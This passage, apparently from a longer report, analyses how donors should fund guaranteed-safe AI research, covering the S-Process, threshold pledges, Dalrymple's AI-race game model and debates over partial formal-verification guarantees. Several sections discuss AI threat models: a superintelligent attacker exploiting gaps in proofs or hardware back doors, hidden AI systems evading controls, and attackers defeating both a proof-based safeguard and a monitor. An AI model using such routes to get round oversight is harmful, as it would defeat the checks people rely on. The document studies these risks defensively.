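The rule fails when a slope rises. If both bets start at £20m and donors hand out £230m, £1m at a time, every £1m goes to the graduated bet, because the all-or-nothing bet has a slope of zero until it receives another £30m. Its slope would then rise to 0.5, but it never receives any of the money. The donors gain about 76 units instead of the 108 they would gain from the best split.

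The rule would still work here if the donors had less than about £131m between them. Putting everything into the graduated bet would then be best, because they could not get far enough up the other curve to make up for the money spent on its flat stretch.

The same problem can arise when a programme's parts are complementary. Suppose a programme's value is the product of three components, each at 0.3, and that raising one component by 0.1 costs as much as another project that reliably adds 0.02 on the same scale of value. The first step would add only 0.009, so the rule rejects the programme. Raising all three components to 0.9 would take 18 such steps and add 0.702, an average of 0.039 per step, which is nearly twice what the other project adds for the same money.

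Donors face this problem even when they share the same values. Suppose 23 donors have £10m each and all plan to support the graduated bet. If one switches alone, the graduated bet loses 1.5 units and the all-or-nothing bet gains nothing. No donor has a reason to switch first, even though all of them would prefer that 19 of them switched. The missed lunch in the last section is the same problem with much less money at stake.

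### How the S-Process represents marginal value

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software to apply this kind of marginal reasoning. It organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and much of the money goes to AI safety. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the method is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because it simulates many ways in which the funder could delegate decisions. Twelve grant evaluators, known as recommenders, took part in 2025.

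Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much another dollar would be worth at each level of funding. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values giving each of them another dollar to direct. The software then hands out the budget in small steps, typically $1,000. At each step, it picks the recommender to whom the funder most values giving the next dollar, and gives the money to the applicant for whom that recommender values it most. It then moves $1,000 along the relevant curves and repeats the process until the budget runs out. An applicant can therefore receive money even if only one recommender is enthusiastic. In 2025 the fund also added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves, and the funder could adjust the final amounts.

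The software requires these curves to stay flat or fall, so a recommender cannot enter a project whose next dollar becomes more valuable as the total grows. This restriction makes the step-by-step rule safe, as explained above, but it also means recommenders cannot accurately enter the all-or-nothing bet, whose slope is zero up to £50m and 0.5 afterwards.

A recommender would have to approximate the all-or-nothing payoff. Entering zero throughout would ensure that the bet got nothing. The alternative is to spread its value evenly from £20m to £250m, which gives a flat 0.43 per £1m, but the software would then treat small amounts as useful when they are not. With a further £60m to allocate between the two bets, it would send £52m to the graduated one, until the value of another £1m there also fell to 0.43, and the last £8m to the all-or-nothing one. That would leave the all-or-nothing bet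 at £28m, well short of the point where money begins to help.

The problem is less serious for the grants that the S-Process usually makes. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33m across many organisations, and one of the largest awards, to the AI Futures Project, was about $2m. Most of the money went to general support, which an organisation can spend on its best work first, so a falling curve describes the value of extra money reasonably well. For 2026, the fund expects to distribute between $20m and $40m. A programme that needed an extra £191m would need several times the whole round, so the fund could not cover it whatever curves the software allowed.

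The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports, as a guide for other donors, the results of rerunning the round with larger budgets. With an extra $5m, the charity SecureBio would have received another $780,000, and METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, another $220,000. With an extra $15m, the figures were $950,000 and $1.21m. SecureBio's share fell from about 16 per cent of the first $5m to less than 2 per cent of the next $10m, while METR's rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. METR's share could have risen without its own curves rising, since it grows whenever competing curves fall faster. The fund also changed how it divided money among recommenders after the first $5m, which may explain part of the shift. Even so, a donor who wanted to follow these recommendations would need to know how much other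 donors had already given in response to them.

### Conditional pledges and lead funders

Donors who would each give if enough others did can make threshold pledges, which are binding promises to pay a sum only if the pledges together reach a stated total. The 19 donors who should have moved to the all-or-nothing bet could each pledge £10m on condition that the project's total reaches £210m, so that none of them risks being the only one to move.

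The pledge target is hard to choose when nobody knows the true cost. Raising funding for the all-or-nothing bet from £20m to £100m adds an average of 0.31 units per extra £1m. The average is 0.38 if funding rises from £20m to £150m, and 0.43 if it rises from £20m to £250m. A higher target therefore makes better use of each pound, but it is less likely to attract enough pledges, and the money may sit idle while donors wait. Making pledges conditional on reaching the target also protects donors only from a shortage of partners. If the project is infeasible, as it is nine times out of ten in this example, reaching the target means that donors lose more money. They could limit that loss by releasing the money in stages.

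Threshold pledges also tempt donors to claim too much credit. If the project needs all 19 pledges to go ahead, each donor can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without their pledge. The extra £190m is worth 80 units in total, but if each donor claims all 80, the claims add up to 1,520.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes pledges under which the funder instead adds a fixed amount for each dollar an organisation raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The applicant chooses the rate and the deadline. At a rate of 2 to 1, for example, $50,000 of outside donations would bring in $100,000 from the funder. In the 2025 round, matching pledges made up about $9.7m of the $34.33m recommended.

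The S-Process rewards applicants who accept such terms. It estimates the value of an organisation's recommended funding with and without the outside donations it attributes to the match, then divides the first figure by the second. If the funding is worth 12 units with the donations and 8 without, the software multiplies every recommender's curve for that organisation by 1.5. This can move the organisation up the ranking, but it doesn't stop a falling curve from falling.

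A matching pledge also pays out when an organisation raises only part of its target. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that an organisation need not raise the full amount, although matching payments must reach at least $10,000 a quarter. This suits a project with a graduated payoff, which can use any amount. For an all-or-nothing project, matching could raise the total from £20m to £40m, with the funder's money spent as promised, and still achieve nothing if the project needs more. A funder who wanted to help such a project reach the amount it needs would have to make the payment depend on the project's total funding.

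A lead funder can also cross the flat stretch alone and leave others to continue. In the example, that means giving £30m to take the all-or-nothing bet from £20m to £50m. The gift adds nothing immediately, whereas the same £30m in the graduated bet would add about 22 units. But later donors then face a slope of 0.5 instead of zero. Once the graduated bet has reached £60m, small donors following the simple rule will give to the all-or-nothing bet without any pledge or agreement.

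The lead funder's choice is right only if at least about £101m follows. With less, the lead funder would have done better to join everyone else in the graduated bet. The gift may also deter the donors it was meant to attract if they assume that a project with a large grant no longer needs them.

With complementary parts, the lead funder can instead pay for the components that nobody else wants to start. Raising the world model and the specification from 0.3 to 0.9 each adds 0.216 of the full value even if the verifier doesn't improve, and it makes any later improvement to the verifier worth nine times as much. Whether this is better than starting with the verifier depends on which component other funders are willing to pay for, and on which would find a buyer even if the other two were never built.

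## A threshold in ARIA's 2024 game model

The payoffs in the last two sections were invented, but Dalrymple gave a formal reason to expect an all-or-nothing payoff from guaranteed-safe AI in an appendix to his original plan for ARIA's programme. He hoped that rival AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the period of acute risk was over. In his model, such an agreement can hold only if the wait is short enough or the safe systems earn enough in the meantime. If research achieves neither, the rivals behave exactly as they would have without it.

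### The game and its parameters

Two players each choose a safe or mainstream design, and one of them wins the race. If there is an accident, both players get 0. If a mainstream system wins without an accident, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1, which Dalrymple calls β. If a safe system wins, the loser gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple assumes that a safe design would be multilateral.

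Dalrymple puts the chance of an accident at 0.6 per cent with safe design and 50 per cent with mainstream design. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a safe player beats a mainstream one only 5 per cent of the time. He uses 50 per cent as a "minimally confident" figure rather than a forecast, and defends it in a footnote as the probability with the smallest maximum possible error.

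Safe design has a cost, because for the first T years it brings in only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would earn. Dalrymple discounts later income at 5.33 per cent a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote, so each year counts for γ = 1/1.0533 of the year before. The share of mainstream AI's value that safe design retains over all time is then

α = α₀ · (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

For a successful programme he takes T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9 per cent, which makes α about 0.66. He publishes these expected payoffs:

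| A player's own choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 is the expected payoff for a mainstream player facing a safe one. The mainstream player wins 95 per cent of the time and then avoids an accident half the time, which contributes 0.475. The rest comes from the times the safe player wins. If both players choose mainstream, each would average 0.55 without accidents, but the even chance of an accident halves that to 0.275.

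### The longest wait that players will accept

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Dalrymple published the parameters and the payoffs above, and the thresholds that follow are arithmetic from them. For any α, a player whose rival chooses safe design gets:

safe: 0.994 · 0.995 · α ≈ 0.989α

mainstream: 0.95 · 0.5 + 0.05 · 0.994 · 0.99 · α ≈ 0.475 + 0.049α

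Mutual safety is an equilibrium only if safe design keeps at least about half of mainstream AI's value (α of about 0.505 or more). Below that threshold, a player does better by switching to mainstream AI.

If safe systems earn nothing in the interim, α stays above this threshold for waits of up to about 13.1 years. Interim earnings of 5 per cent raise this limit to about 14.2 years, and earnings of 16.9 per cent raise it to about 17.4 years. If earnings are above 50.5 per cent, there is no limit.

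In the main text, Dalrymple asks for a wait of less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. These conditions approximate the threshold well, but a programme could meet both and still miss it. For example, a 14.5-year wait with 5.5 per cent of that value gives an α of 0.500. A 15-year wait would need about 8.6 per cent to meet the threshold.

Progress that leaves α below the threshold has no value in this game. According to Dalrymple, safe design was perceived at the time as requiring a 30-year wait and earning 3 per cent of the value, which gives an α of 0.23. If research cut the wait to 20 years and raised the share to 5 per cent, α would rise to 0.39, but both players would still choose mainstream design and get 0.275 each. At the threshold, mutual safety becomes possible and is worth 0.50 to each player, up from 0.275. Beyond the threshold, its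 value keeps rising with α.

The jump would come at a lower α if the players could make a binding agreement. Both prefer mutual safety to mutual mainstream design once α exceeds about 0.278, but below 0.505 each would do better still by defecting. An enforceable treaty could solve this prisoner's dilemma, and it would raise the longest acceptable wait with no interim earnings from 13.1 years to about 24.6.

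A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post about the plan, doubts that anyone would volunteer for a "95% safety tax" and suspects that it would need worldwide enforcement. The term overstates the loss in the model, which is 95 per cent only during the waiting period. Over a 14-year wait, the loss comes to about half of the total discounted value, roughly what a mainstream player expects to lose to accidents. But the commenter is right that the players would have to give up almost all of AI's immediate income, and the model assumes that they can afford to.

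### Confidence in the other player

Crossing the threshold makes mutual safety stable, but mutual mainstream design remains stable too. With Dalrymple's published payoffs, a player whose rival chooses mainstream design gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safe design. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another forum post, points out that both players prefer the better equilibrium, but each needs assurance that the other will choose it too.

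The payoffs also determine how much assurance a player needs. If q is the probability that the other player chooses safe design, then safe design is the better choice when

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) ≥ 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q),

which requires q to be at least about 57 per cent. The requirement is higher nearer the threshold, and at the threshold itself a player would have to be certain. Dalrymple's chart marks three combinations of waiting time and interim earnings, and the last three columns are arithmetic from his parameters:

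| Point on the chart | Wait and interim earnings | α | Is mutual safety an equilibrium? | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | No | None is enough |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years, 6% | 0.54 | Yes | 87% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | Yes | 57% |

(The accessible version of the plan gives the last point's earnings as 20 per cent, which would lower the confidence needed to about 55 per cent.)

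The middle row matters most because players act on what they believe. Even if the programme succeeded, each player would need to be 87 per cent confident that the other would choose safety, until they learned that the true position was better. If the programme left them expecting a wait of 15 years instead of 13, mutual safety would no longer be an equilibrium.

Higher earnings extend the deadline and reduce the confidence a player needs, but they can't remove the mainstream equilibrium. Even if safe design cost nothing, so that α was 1, a player who chose it against a mainstream rival would get only about 0.10, because the rival would usually win. The player would still need about 28 per cent confidence.

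Because the required confidence falls gradually, a funder who doesn't know how much the players trust each other should expect the value of progress to rise gradually beyond the threshold. Uncertainty about the cost smoothed out the funding threshold in the last section in much the same way. The funder might also get more from work on trust than from more research. Ammann judged in 2026 that timely international consensus had become less likely, which means a lower q in this model.

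In an experiment on such races, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. They attribute unsafe development to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not to risk preferences alone. This finding supports the emphasis on confidence in the other player, but also suggests that confidence could collapse after one unsafe move. The players in Dalrymple's model choose only once, so they cannot react to earlier moves.

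### What an accident is likely to cost

The threshold depends heavily on the 50 per cent accident risk. If players think mainstream AI is safer than that, they have less reason to give up income for a guarantee. The table keeps Dalrymple's other parameters and again gives arithmetic from them:

| Accident risk with mainstream design | α needed | Longest wait with no interim earnings | With 5% | With 16.9% |
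|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.8 years | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 0.71 | 6.7 years | 7.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 0.505 | 13.1 years | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
| 70% | 0.30 | 23.0 years | 25.5 years | 35.1 years |

At a risk of 10 per cent, which many people would consider appalling, no plausible research programme would finish in time. Interim earnings hardly help, because there are so few years to earn them.

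Dalrymple tested this sensitivity in a chart that shows the four payoffs as the accident risk changes. As the risk rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and finally to a game with no conflict, in which safe design is best whatever the other player does. He drew the chart with a discount rate of 1 per cent, for players who care about the distant future, and with those parameters the stag hunt begins at a risk of about 9 per cent and ends at about 90. At the 5.33 per cent discount rate he uses elsewhere, it would begin at about 34 per cent.

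The discount rate has a large effect on the deadline too. At 1 per cent a year, the longest wait with no interim earnings is about 69 years instead of 13.1, while at 10 per cent it is about 7. The deadline reflects the players' impatience and isn't a forecast of when mainstream AI will become dangerous, so a funder can't treat 13 or 15 years as the time left to finish the research.

Both players also have to believe that the risk is high enough. If one puts it at 50 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, the second will choose mainstream design at an α of 0.66, and the first, knowing this, will do the same. Dalrymple accepted a version of this condition before he joined ARIA's programme. He said that the case for a coalition relied on decision-makers believing that even the winner of a race faced a nontrivial chance of existential catastrophe, in an answer quoted in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad’s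 Bold Plan for Alignment*. He was more optimistic than some that this belief was already widespread.

Because of the way α is calculated, giving an accident a value of 0 also assumes that a year without AI income is no better than a year after an accident. That may be fair for a failed product, but it is strange for a catastrophe that could kill the players. If an accident is instead as far below zero as winning is above it, even the 30-year wait with 3 per cent earnings passes the threshold, and the confidence needed at Dalrymple's 10-year point drops from 57 to about 22 per cent. If an accident were about eight times as bad as winning is good, safe design would be the best choice at the 10-year point whatever the other player did.

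*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different race model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about severity. Its players race however large the catastrophe is, because the harm would fall on both of them and so cancels out of the conditions that determine when they deploy. In Dalrymple's game the harm doesn't cancel completely, because a player who chooses safe design makes an accident less likely. But against a mainstream rival, that choice lowers the chance only from 50 to about 47.5 per cent, so the accident has to be very bad before restraint is the better choice. In both models a player acting alone can do little about a shared risk, and the main difference is whether the players can escape it by acting together.

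*Against racing to AGI* (2025) recommends reading payoff tables of this kind only for the order of the outcomes. The stag hunt itself needs only the order of 0.66, 0.51, 0.28 and 0.08, but the deadlines depend on the exact numbers, so they are less reliable. A funder can safely conclude only that a threshold may exist, and that it comes sooner for players who are patient and worried about accidents.

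### More players, more choices and moving odds

Real races have more than two competitors. If mutual safety requires everyone to take part, we can treat a player's rivals as a single opponent who is safe only if all of them are. The player then needs 57 per cent confidence that all the rivals will be safe. With two independent rivals, that requires about 75 per cent confidence in each, and with four, about 87 per cent. The probabilities multiply, which is also why complementary research components are so fragile.

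Developers can also choose among more than two options. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which any number of competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows development, and the fastest competitor wins. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut safety a little, which encourages the others to cut theirs. When safety is a matter of degree, research that reduces this slowdown could raise the level of safety firms choose without making them switch abruptly from mainstream to safe AI. Allowing only two choices may therefore account for some of the sharpness of Dalrymple's threshold.

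His probabilities are fixed as well. A safe player has a 5 per cent chance of beating a mainstream one whether the safe system earns 3 or 50 per cent of mainstream AI's value. That chance seems unlikely to stay constant, since verification tools good enough to raise earnings might also speed up development. The assumption matters because, at the 10-year point, a 37 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make safe design the best choice whatever the rival did. Research that closed the gap in speed could remove the mainstream equilibrium, which higher earnings can't do.

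In other models, the risk builds up over time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race of at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The more often a company has chosen unsafe development, the greater its risk of losing everything at the end, although unsafe development still has the higher payoff in every round. An accident ruins only the company that took the risk, whereas in Dalrymple's game it ruins both players. Each company therefore has its own reason to be cautious, without needing to trust anyone else.

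### What the game leaves out

The model treats each player as either wholly safe or wholly mainstream, so it can't represent a guarantee that covers only one sector. A verified grid controller in a country that otherwise uses mainstream AI adds nothing to any of the four payoffs. Dalrymple did value partial successes of this kind, as his three planned demonstrations show. The model describes only his most ambitious aim, so it can't establish that the programme as a whole has an all-or-nothing payoff.

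In the model, if safe design carried an accident risk of 10 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, the α needed would rise only from 0.505 to about 0.56, and the deadline with no interim earnings would come about two years earlier. A rough guarantee that arrives two years sooner is therefore about as good for reaching an agreement as a nearly perfect one, although the players would face a much higher accident risk.

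Partial successes could also make mainstream AI less dangerous, for example by hardening power grids and software against attack. In the mainstream equilibrium, each ten-point cut in the accident risk is worth 0.055 to each player, so this payoff is graduated even within the model. But safer mainstream AI also weakens the case for an agreement. If hardening cut the risk from 50 to 30 per cent, mutual safety would stop being an equilibrium at the 10-year point, because it requires a risk of at least 34 per cent there. Each player would then get 0.385 for certain, instead of 0.66 with an agreement or 0.275 without one. On these numbers, hardening leaves the players better off unless the chance of an agreement without it was above about 29 per cent.

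## Arguments over whether a partial guarantee is worth anything

Dalrymple's game does not account for a guarantee that covers only one power grid or one kind of attack, and researchers disagree about what such a guarantee is worth. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different dangers in mind. Proofs that rule out nine of the ten ways into a computer system will keep out most thieves, but they may hardly slow down a superintelligent attacker.

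### Why a single gap might ruin everything

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their case for a complete guarantee on Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. Because a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious or serves a malicious person. They therefore want proofs that hold against "even a superintelligent adversary".

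The theorem doesn't show that a system is unsafe just because nobody has proved it safe, since a proof may exist that nobody has found. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this but still want an explicit proof, because otherwise people have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fake. The theorem also doesn't show how hard a violation would be to carry out. Nobody can prove that an outsider will never log into a computer, since the outsider might guess the key. But each guess at a 128-bit key has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right, so a bound on the probability can be good enough where an absolute proof is impossible.

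The gap between a proof and the physical system is more worrying. A proof holds only relative to its world model, so an attacker will look for whatever the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack on a chip in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the software would not cover the capacitor. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have already broken some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Both groups propose extending proofs to the chips and sensors. That makes the programme much larger, and each layer's guarantee depends on the layers below it.

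Tegmark and Omohundro write in their abstract that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. This is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. Later they call provable safety "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, which is a much stronger claim because it implies that every approach without a guarantee will probably fail. They still see value in partial results, and expect "huge wins" from specifications that are easy to write, as in cybersecurity.

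Omohundro repeated both views in 2024, in the discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, and this can be done piece by piece. But the end state he envisioned requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then would be the most dangerous. That year, he and Ben Goldhaber, who helped to coordinate *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued for a graduated payoff, saying that each extension of provably secure infrastructure would make an AI takeover harder.

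### One way in, or every step of a plan

The attacker's ability can change the shape of the payoff curve even if the proofs stay the same. Suppose a system has ten ways in, all equally easy, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones are closed tries some of them at random. The table gives the chance that the attack fails:

| Ways in closed by proofs | Attacker tries 1 | Attacker tries 3 | Attacker tries all 10 |
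|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each proof adds ten percentage points to the chance of stopping the weakest attacker, but the strongest is stopped only once all ten proofs are in place. If AI lets ordinary criminals try more ways into a system, the payoff from securing it moves towards all-or-nothing before anyone builds a superintelligence. In practice, the last way in may be slow or expensive to use, so the first nine proofs would usually be worth something even against a strong attacker.

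Other attacks succeed only if every step in a series works. One example is a plot in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro, who give this example, want a guarantee at every stage, covering the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones. But one sound guarantee would be enough to stop the plot. If four guarantees each independently had an even chance of stopping it, the payoff would be graduated. The first guarantee would reduce the plot's chance of success the most, from 100 to 50 per cent, and the fourth would reduce it from 12.5 to about 6 per cent.

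This argument assumes the attacker can't avoid the guarded stages. That is plausible for terrorists with a capable chatbot, but less so for an autonomous AI system with its own factories. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that such a system could build what it needed underground or off the planet, so protecting existing infrastructure was a partial solution at best. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems were potentially a huge problem. He hoped sensor networks might support treaties against them, but said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

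### The case for graduated value

A proof can rule out a whole class of failure even if it leaves others possible. For example, if a program is proved to have no buffer overflows, a common flaw in which data spills past the memory set aside for it, testers can spend their time on other flaws. This argument applies wherever attackers could exploit a known type of flaw or accidents could trigger it, even without advanced AI.

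Guarantees also come in degrees. The full scales from Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and implementation | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| **1** | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences | Ad hoc testing |
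| **2** | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models made by people | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| **3** | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests of a property, with the best automated evaluations |
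| **4** | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Black-box fuzzing, which uses the system's responses to generate harder tests |
| **5** | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
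| **6** | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| **7** | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing |
| **8** | – | – | Level 7, with a measure of what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| **9** | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
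| **10** | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The levels are ranked, but the ranking doesn't measure how much each step is worth. Moving a verifier from level 3 to 4 may find a few more bugs, while moving from 7 to 8 gives the first strong guarantee. Levels on the three scales also can't be added together, because the components depend on one another. A single system can mix levels, with very rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

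Engineers have often gained a great deal from theory without a complete guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this improvement, which is at least sixtyfold, without having to prove that a bridge would never fall. But wind and traffic don't target a bridge's weakest point as an attacker would, so the example supports the value of partial guarantees against accidents better than against attacks.

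Combining methods raises a similar problem. If a proof-based safeguard and a separate monitor each miss 1 dangerous event in 100, and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can look for an input that defeats both, and the combined failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 100, no better than with one safeguard alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues' case doesn't depend on achieving a complete guarantee. They describe the various approaches as complementary and recommend an "anytime" portfolio, which would include easier methods such as testing as well as more ambitious ones, and would provide the best available protection whenever dangerous systems arrive. They expect to need guarantees based on a world model from level 3 of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which rank AI systems by how dangerous they are. A level 3 system substantially raises the risk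 of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomy. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that researchers might obtain a guarantee in other ways, such as extracting an understandable set of rules from a neural network and proving those rules safe.

Of the graduated payoffs, the one from tools depends on the fewest assumptions about AI. A verified subroutine stays verified when another programmer uses it, as long as the conditions in its proof still hold. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to build large libraries of such subroutines. These would be valuable against a superintelligence, a criminal or a careless programmer, though for the most dangerous systems they would have to be ready in time.

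### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

Sceptics doubt that anyone will reach the complete guarantee, so they think a large payoff for reaching it adds little to the expected value of the research. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that scientists can only approximate the physical world. He adds that if proofs of real-world safety were remotely practical, people would already have produced several because of their commercial value.

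Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. According to the analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure, and Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, so eliminating software failures would raise the success rate from about 50 to 60 per cent. Dickson presents this as a limit of verification. Ten more successes in every hundred missions would still be a substantial graduated payoff, though the example involves no attacker or advanced AI.

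His case is stronger for biology. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds is just as doubtful in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the knowledge such a proof would need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

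A commenter on the essay calls the whole-body simulation a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This narrower guarantee needs no model of the body. It could stop a terrorist who wanted to copy smallpox, but not one whose AI system could design a virus that was not on the list. Dickson's objection still applies to the more ambitious proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software that refuses to produce anything not provably safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system verifying that a sequence's risk stays below a conservative limit.

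Another commenter on the essay distinguishes two kinds of proof. Proving that a program resists attack is hard but seems achievable, because its programmers can write down what they want it to do. Proving that it will never harm anything else is far harder. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server, and no proof can rule that out unless the specification already describes the bug. The infrastructure programme mostly needs the first kind of proof, but guaranteeing that a general-purpose AI system is harmless requires the second. The most valuable guarantee is therefore also the least likely to be achieved.

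Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include a range of possible human behaviour, and the system can be required to be safe for all of it, so the model need not predict exactly what people will do. They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This second reply seems weaker, because an AI system needs to predict the results of only one working plan to do harm, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might try.

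Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems they can verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of their verified systems to be neural networks. Instead, neural networks would discover the knowledge, and AI systems would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but thinks such software would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. If he is right, the technical programme could succeed and still leave the most dangerous systems without a guarantee.

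Dickson also questions the idea that anyone could check a safety proof for themselves. A buyer might verify every line of a proof about a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. With a chatbot on a distant server, the user can't even inspect the machine. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. This objection assumes an untrustworthy supplier, and it matters less to an operator who builds and inspects its own controller.

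Young argues in a newer paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that efforts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental barriers. Young also reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The same is true of checking whether a formula in propositional logic can be satisfied, but Tegmark and Omohundro point out that existing solvers do very well on practical cases of that problem. A funder can't tell from a worst-case result how often engineers will meet such cases, especially if the engineers can choose the design.

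Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that under their definitions a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and an AGI always matches or exceeds human capability. The result therefore concerns the most general systems and an unusually demanding form of safety. It does not rule out a guarantee for a grid controller, which doesn't have to match people at everything.

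Most of this criticism makes full success look less likely without reducing the value of partial success. Dickson expects verification to help make self-driving cars safer, where improvements could save thousands of lives a year, and to reduce failures in the software that runs power plants and water treatment. He recommends looking elsewhere for protection against the greatest AI threats. Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims, but he supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio. On their view, guaranteed-safe AI offers modest benefits that grow with partial progress, but has almost no chance of the large additional payoff from full success.

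### A bet on an unpickable lock

One of these disagreements became a wager. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that was provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Goldhaber accepted and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, so he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 1 in 11.

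Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified that a lock design cannot be mechanically picked and has manufactured at least three copies. If someone has done both, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand secure keys. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

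Even for a lock, a guarantee depends heavily on the specification, which has to define picking. One participant in the discussion asked whether using an electronic key that adjusted its own shape would count as picking. Omohundro suggested defeating such a key by separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the correct pattern from the keyhole.

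If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, funders will learn something about demand but little about whether such a proof is possible. A successful lock would be good evidence that proofs can cover a simple physical object under attack from skilled people. It would be much weaker evidence about security against an AI system that could attack the whole building, and it would not stop a burglar from entering a house through a window.

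### When partial success does harm

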